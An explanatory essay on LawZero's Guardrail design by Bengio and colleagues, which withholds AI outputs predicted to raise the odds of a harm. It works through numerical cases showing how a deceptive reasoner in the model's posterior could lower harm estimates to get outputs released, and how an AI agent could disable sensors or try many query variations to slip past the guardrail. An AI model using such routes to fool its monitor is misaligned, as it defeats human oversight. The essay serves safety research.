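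One way around the problem is to ask how probable a given causal model is. Each causal model is itself a yes-or-no variable, separate from the statements whose values its equations set. Its posterior probability depends on its length and fit, which the reasoner can't alter by giving a false answer. Bengio and colleagues note that one could extend the queries to cover these variables. A user could then learn that the causal model containing the reasoner has a posterior probability of 0.97.

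That person would still have to recognise what the program contains. The rules of the Game of Life and a starting pattern contain no description of an agent. If intelligent beings eventually appeared, the person could find them only by running the program for a very long time or by reasoning about what it would produce. The hypotheses with the shortest descriptions in the original argument are therefore also among the hardest to inspect.

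A real Predictor's hypotheses are likely to be easier to inspect. It can't run such a program, so it would have to consider the idea in a shorter form, such as the statement that the operators of a simulation decide what is true. Bengio and colleagues expect that if the model can put an explicitly agentic explanation into words, that explanation will appear among the Explainer's proposals, where people can see it. A reader would surely notice a statement about simulation operators in an explanation of why the owner of a well put up a notice. People reading the explanations would still miss any beliefs that the network can't put into words.

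If the Explainer samples explanations in proportion to their posterior weight, a hypothesis that rarely appears can do little harm. A rival with a weight of 0.97 will appear almost every time. One with a weight of 0.03 will be absent from ten explanations about 74% of the time, but it can't move the answer by more than 0.03. The exception is many different rivals that each have little weight but all move the answer in the same direction. Each would look like an oddity on its own, and a reviewer would have to notice what they had in common.

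Some checks don't depend on explanations. After training, one could draw a random sample of questions that are measurable but not yet measured, and then measure them. The reasoner's choices are part of a hypothesis that was fixed before the draw, so it can't be accurate only on the questions drawn. If it lies about one question in ten, thirty measurements will catch at least one lie with probability 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. A reasoner that lies about one question in a million will almost certainly go undetected, and so will one that lies only about beliefs and motives, which nobody can include in the draw.

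## Asking a guardrail whether an action will do harm

The most important truth query in LawZero's design is whether releasing an output would make some harm more likely. The designers choose this harm, which Bengio and colleagues call H, and describe it in ordinary language. For example, H could be that people have lost much of their ability to inspect the system or shut it down. Before an answer goes out, the *Scaffold*, the ordinary code around the Predictor, queries the Predictor for the probability of H with and without the release. A Predictor used this way is called a *Guardrail*.

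The Scaffold can ask the same question about what another AI system is about to do. Bengio and colleagues listed protection from unsafe AI agents as one of the design's three main uses in their 2025 outline, and LawZero still expects to use it to block harmful actions by other systems. A shifted answer about such an action can do more damage than one about a well, because the Scaffold may act on it before anyone sees it.

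### The rule

The rule compares log-odds, with logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

rise = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, release nothing).

Here q is the answer awaiting release, and c is the context, which can include earlier queries. A negative difference counts as zero. The Guardrail withholds the answer if the difference is at least a threshold α, and otherwise releases it.

With a threshold of 0.5, an output can multiply the odds of harm by almost e^0.5, or about 1.65, before the Guardrail stops it. If the probability of harm would otherwise be 0.02, the cut-off is about 0.033. A baseline of one in a million gives a cut-off of 1.65 in a million, and a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.62. The rule therefore allows a much smaller increase in probability for rare disasters than for harms that are already likely.

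The query treats the release of an answer as an action, not as an observation. If the Predictor received the release as an observation, it might treat it as evidence that a Guardrail had found the answer safe. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that supposing a release can change the Predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past.

Releasing an answer can also affect whether it is correct. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on it. The Scaffold therefore looks for a value of q that the Predictor would still give after taking the release into account, and there may be more than one. For example, a forecast of 0.05 might keep depositors calm and one of 0.9 might frighten them, so that each would be correct once published. The Scaffold may then choose the one with less predicted harm, provided it follows explicit rules that people can audit. The designers' aims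 therefore determine which forecast the public sees.

### Three cases

Set the threshold at 0.5, and suppose every hypothesis gives harm a probability of 0.02 if nothing goes out. The log-odds are then −3.89.

In the first case, the Predictor's honest estimate of the probability of harm after the release is 0.20. The log-odds are −1.39, a rise of 2.5, so the Guardrail withholds the output.

In the second case, a hypothesis with a weight of 0.97 contains a reasoner who decides whether H is true, and who keeps the probability of harm at 0.02 in order to get the output released. The remaining hypotheses still give 0.20. The estimate is

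0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.0254.

The rise is now 0.24, so the Guardrail releases the output.

In the third case, a hypothesis with a weight of 0.03 contains a malicious agent who will use the output to do harm with probability 0.9. The other hypotheses give 0.02. The estimate is

0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.0464.

The rise is 0.87, and the Guardrail withholds the output.

The reasoner in the second case succeeds only if the estimate stays below 0.033, which requires the reassuring hypothesis to have a weight above 0.93. In the terms of the previous section, its advantage in fit must exceed its extra length by about 3.7 bits. The malicious agent in the third case can stop a release with a weight of only 0.014. This asymmetry favours caution, but it shrinks when the danger is less obvious. If the honest estimate were 0.04, the Guardrail would withhold the output on that estimate alone,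 but a reassuring hypothesis with a weight of 0.38 could get it released.

The averaging in these cases follows the law of total probability, which a trained Predictor may violate. The Predictor can answer directly or average over statements from the Explainer, and the two results should agree. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether the judgments of leading language models follow this law when the models must infer the unobserved variable from evidence. A disagreement could change a Guardrail's decision. For example, a Predictor might give the malicious agent a probability of 0.03 when asked about it, but still answer 0.02 when asked directly about harm, so the Guardrail would release the output. Comparing the two results would reveal this mistake even if nobody knew the true probability, but it would not detect the reasoner in the second case, because both methods would correctly return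 0.0254.

### When a malicious agent makes the system more cautious

Bengio and colleagues reply to the worry about malicious agents in the posterior partly by appealing to caution. They argue in Appendix C.3 that if the posterior models such an agent and fits its effects, it will give the agent's harms a high probability, which pushes the Guardrail towards withholding.

The third case works this way, and so do attempts by agents to mislead the Predictor with false evidence. Suppose documents assert that an output is safe to release, with the same prior and the same possible hidden author as in the earlier example. The probability of harm after release is 0.02 if the claim is true and 0.20 if it is false. With thirty agreeing documents, the probability that the output is safe is 0.11, so the estimate of harm is 0.18 and the Guardrail withholds the output. Ten documents give a rise of about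 0.6, which is still too high. With four, the probability of safety is 0.97, and the Guardrail releases the output. If a Guardrail accounts for a possible hidden author, flooding the data with assurances therefore makes it more likely to withhold the output.

The reply depends on the release changing what the agent does. If the malicious agent would do harm with probability 0.9 with or without the output, both estimates would be 0.0464 and the rise would be zero. Bengio and colleagues intend this, since they want to count only the harm that a release adds. A fixed limit of 0.033 on the probability of harm would block every output, even a weather forecast, for as long as the possibility of such an agent kept the Predictor's estimate above the limit. But the rule also permits outputs that make a likely disaster slightly more likely. If the output raised the agent's chance of success from 0.8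 to 0.9, the rise would be only 0.07.

The second case is a more serious exception. The posterior contains an agent with harmful aims, but the hypothesis uses that agent to decide that H is false instead of describing the agent's harms as events in the world. Including the agent lowers the estimate from 0.20 to 0.0254, which makes the system less cautious. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that such a hypothesis would gain a weight of 0.97, but the appeal to caution does not add to them.

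A reasoner with a weight of only 1.3% could also exploit the Guardrail's caution to block an answer, by making H true whenever that answer goes out. Little is lost if the answer is a dangerous recipe, but a lot if it is a flood warning. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the safe choice, and say that other situations need a separate analysis. For example, when the Guardrail supervises an agent, the designers must supply a safe fallback action.

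Appendix C.4 extends the reply to the meaning of H. If the Predictor gives weight to more than one reading of a statement about harm, a dangerous reading that the evidence supports should raise the estimate. Suppose the network gives some weight to the intended reading, "harm occurs", and the rest to "someone records that harm occurs". An AI agent proposes a plan that would do harm with probability 0.9 and disable the sensors, so the probability of recorded harm stays at 0.02. With a 3% weight on the intended reading, the numbers are the same as in the third case and the Guardrail withholds the plan. With a 1% weight, the estimate is 0.0288, the rise is 0.37, and the plan goes ahead.

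More data may not help. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pair of readings and points out that both predict the same data as long as the recording works. Their relative weights therefore stay where the prior put them. If the recording fails, the data will tend to favour the wrong reading, because the data consist of what somebody recorded. The Predictor therefore needs to give the dangerous reading enough weight to cross the threshold, not just avoid ruling it out.

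### The theorem and its two factors

So far the Predictor has matched the posterior, but training might produce one that underestimates harm. Theorem 5.26 limits the probability that it will produce a dangerous one:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training score, so that those in a band are about equally far from the posterior overall. R_shell is the largest fraction of any band that is dangerous before training, when the networks' settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million at every step of training.

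The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, and the overall fraction is an average over the bands, so it has the same bound. It is harder to show that the two factors are small. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so the product could exceed 1, which would make the bound trivial because no fraction can be greater than 1.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start. Gradually harming each user might take 100 replies that the Guardrail wrongly approves, for a total of 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this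 figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

An appendix gives a more careful version using geometry. Suppose a Predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction in a space of d dimensions, and m of those dimensions matter for the harmful plan. On average, a share r = m/d of the squared error falls in those m dimensions. The fraction of Predictors for which the share is at least some larger value v is at most

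exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − r))]).

With d = 1,000, m = 10 and v = 0.1, this is e^−72, or about 4 × 10^−32. A real Predictor answers far more than a thousand different queries, so the fraction would be even smaller.

But a network's errors are not spread evenly in all directions. It uses the same settings to answer many queries, so one mistaken generalisation, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one network in 10,000 made that generalisation, R_shell could be around 10^−4 instead of 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions that many Predictors share and the training score barely penalises. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer matters far more than the exponent in the idealised calculation.

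The argument about C_bad is that training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if danger were correlated with something that affects training, such as gradient size. One could check whether such quantities predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous. One could also search a band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Sampling is also difficult because a network with random settings almost never predicts as well as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics might help.

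An agent outside the Predictor could also supply the coordination. Suppose a Guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, with no pattern to its mistakes. An AI agent that tries a thousand independent variations will get at least one approved with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. The Predictor has no aims and its errors are scattered, but the agent has selected the queries where those errors serve its purpose. If the posterior accounted for this search, many Predictors with scattered errors would count as dangerous, and there would be no reason to expect dangerous Predictors to be rare. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from the theorem's intended scope. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists an agent that learns to find loopholes in the risk estimator as an open problem.

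### Harm as the posterior computes it

The theorem's reach depends on what "dangerous" means. Definition 5.15 in the paper by Bengio and colleagues measures the risk of a Predictor Q as

risk(Q) = logit P(H | the Guardrail uses Q) − logit P(H | nothing ever goes out),

where a negative difference again counts as zero. Q is dangerous if this risk exceeds a limit A_safe, which the designers set for the whole period of use. The Predictor's own estimates determine which answers go out, but P is the posterior, so the posterior determines how much harm those answers count as doing.

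In the second case, with a single release and a limit of 0.5, a Predictor that matches the posterior exactly will release the output. The posterior probability of harm after the release is 0.0254, so the risk is 0.24 and the Predictor is, by definition, not dangerous. Under the honest hypotheses, the same release would have a risk of 2.5.

A Predictor that has somehow kept the honest estimate of 0.20 would withhold the output. It isn't dangerous either, but its estimate is further from the posterior, so training will lower that estimate until the Predictor releases the output. The theorem can hold throughout, because no Predictor in this example has become dangerous by the theorem's definition.

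Bengio and colleagues openly measure safety against the posterior, not the truth. This helps because the posterior is also the training target, so a Predictor's safety in use depends on how closely training approaches that target, and more computing power can help with that. But an agent that affects the posterior changes both the target and the measure of harm. The theorem doesn't detect this effect because it leaves open whether the posterior is adequate.

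Bengio and colleagues also assume *guardrail adequacy*, meaning that a Guardrail using the posterior itself would have a risk of at most A_safe (Remark 5.28). This risk is also measured by the posterior, so the assumption doesn't require the posterior to be right about harm. In the second case this risk is 0.24, so the biased posterior passes.

Guardrail adequacy is about many small risks adding up. Suppose each of ten outputs raises the log-odds of harm by 0.24, and the rises add. The Guardrail releases all ten because each rise is below the threshold of 0.5, but together they raise the log-odds by 2.4 and the probability of harm from 0.02 to about 0.18. Twenty such outputs would raise it to about 0.71. The rule for single releases therefore doesn't guarantee adequacy, and Bengio and colleagues say that somebody must check or assume adequacy for each use of the system.

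One remedy is to divide the total allowance among the releases. Ten releases with a total limit of 0.5 would each get a threshold of 0.05, if the rises add. The Guardrail would then withhold the output in the second case as well, unless the reassuring hypothesis had a weight above 0.994. However, the reasoner would need only about four more bits of advantage to reach that weight, because halving a small threshold raises the requirement by roughly one bit. The lower threshold would also block many more harmless outputs.

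Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that dangerous Predictors are rare after training. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded system's risk approaches the posterior's own risk, which guardrail adequacy keeps within the limit. This result doesn't require C_bad or R_shell, but it depends just as heavily on the posterior.

### Caution about several hypotheses

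The 2024 paper instead bounded harm under the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a committee of wise people whose different theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. In a vote on whether an action is harmful, that member may be in the minority. If the committee adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, however, it cannot underestimate the danger.

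Some hypotheses are more plausible than others, and the paper gives two ways to account for this. The first finds the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, and uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as its estimate. If the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution, this estimate will eventually be at least as high as the true probability of harm.

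The second way doesn't need independent samples. It ranks the hypotheses from highest weight to lowest and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction s of the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The Guardrail then uses the highest estimate of harm from any hypothesis in this credible set.

The table shows the results of both rules, and of the average that the 2026 Guardrail uses, for each of the three cases. The honest hypotheses count as a single hypothesis, s is 0.01, and the guardrail withholds an output when the estimate reaches 0.033.

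| Rule | Honest estimate | Reassuring reasoner, weight 0.97 | Malicious agent, weight 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.20, withhold | 0.025, release | 0.046, withhold |
| Hypothesis with the largest weight × harm | 0.20, withhold | 0.02, release | 0.90, withhold |
| Highest estimate in the credible set | 0.20, withhold | 0.20, withhold | 0.90, withhold |

The first cautious rule fails in the second case. Because 0.97 × 0.02 is larger than 0.03 × 0.20, it uses the reasoner's estimate. Its guarantee doesn't apply here because it holds only if the data eventually single out the true hypothesis. The credible set gives the right result because a reassuring hypothesis cannot lower the highest estimate in the set. It can cause a wrong result only by pushing the honest hypothesis out of the set, which would take odds of more than 99 to 1 in its favor when s is 0.01.

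The credible set also helps with the two readings of harm. If s is small enough, both readings stay in the set for as long as the recording works. The Guardrail can then refuse the first plan that would interfere with the sensors, provided such interference is harmful under the intended reading.

If s is less than δ times the prior weight of the correct hypothesis, that hypothesis stays in the credible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because evidence generated by the correct hypothesis seldom counts heavily against it, the same fact that limited lucky rival hypotheses in the previous section.

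This guarantee makes the Guardrail excessively cautious. Suppose the correct hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe and the prior halves with each bit. For the guarantee to hold with probability 0.99, s must be below about 8 × 10^−33. Now add to the honest hypothesis the sentence "A hidden agent does harm whenever an answer goes out." At one bit per character, the new hypothesis is about 10^16 times less probable than the honest one, which is far from enough to remove it from the set. If no answers have gone out yet, no record contradicts it, and the Guardrail will withhold everything. A version about only the next answer would stay in the set after any number of harmless releases.

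Such a hypothesis would rightly have almost no effect on the average over the posterior. Taking the highest estimate lets an alarming agent with a tiny weight block every action, whereas averaging fails when a reassuring agent has enough weight to hide a danger. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, and suggest that a human mentor who demonstrates harmless actions might reduce it. They also say the credible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

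They tested the rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The 1,024 hypotheses about how the arms' features affected the rewards had equal prior weights and always included the correct one. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a certain limit, so the player's pursuit of high rewards made the game dangerous. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games with each rule.

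With s close to 0, the credible set led the Guardrail to reject almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With s close to 1, the Guardrail rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. For values in between, it performed about as well as it did with the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Caution about several hypotheses therefore brought no clear benefit in this test, though none of the hypotheses contained an agent trying to hide a danger.

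Even a Guardrail using the true probabilities allowed many explosions when it permitted actions with up to a 10% risk, because the risk accumulates over repeated actions. Taking a 10% risk 25 times leads to an explosion with probability 1 − 0.9^25, or 93%.

### Whether the correct hypothesis is included

The guarantees in the 2024 paper hold only if the correct hypothesis has a prior weight above zero, a condition called *realizability*. The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that nobody could enforce this condition independently, and adds that the bound has no fallback if the condition fails.

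That is nearly right. The paper notes that if the observations are independent and the correct hypothesis is missing, the posterior will still concentrate on the hypotheses whose predictions of the observations are closest to the truth. But this doesn't restore the bound on harm, because a hypothesis can predict the observations very well and still be wrong about a harm that nobody has observed, as the hypothesis about recorded harm shows.

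The 2026 paper allows hypotheses of any length, which makes it much more plausible that a correct one is included. But if the correct hypothesis is extremely long, its prior weight is tiny, and s must be smaller still. A narrower range of hypotheses would allow a more useful Guardrail but might leave out the correct one. The strongest form of the criticism is therefore that, even if realizability is achievable, a guarantee that depends on it could require a Guardrail that approves almost nothing.

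Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that use partial explanations, which they hope would avoid the need for a single hypothesis that is correct about everything. A careful person does something similar when thinking through a few ways things could go wrong before taking a risk. Each explanation would only have to be right about the danger in question, so it could be short enough to keep a reasonable weight. The researchers have not yet derived such a bound.
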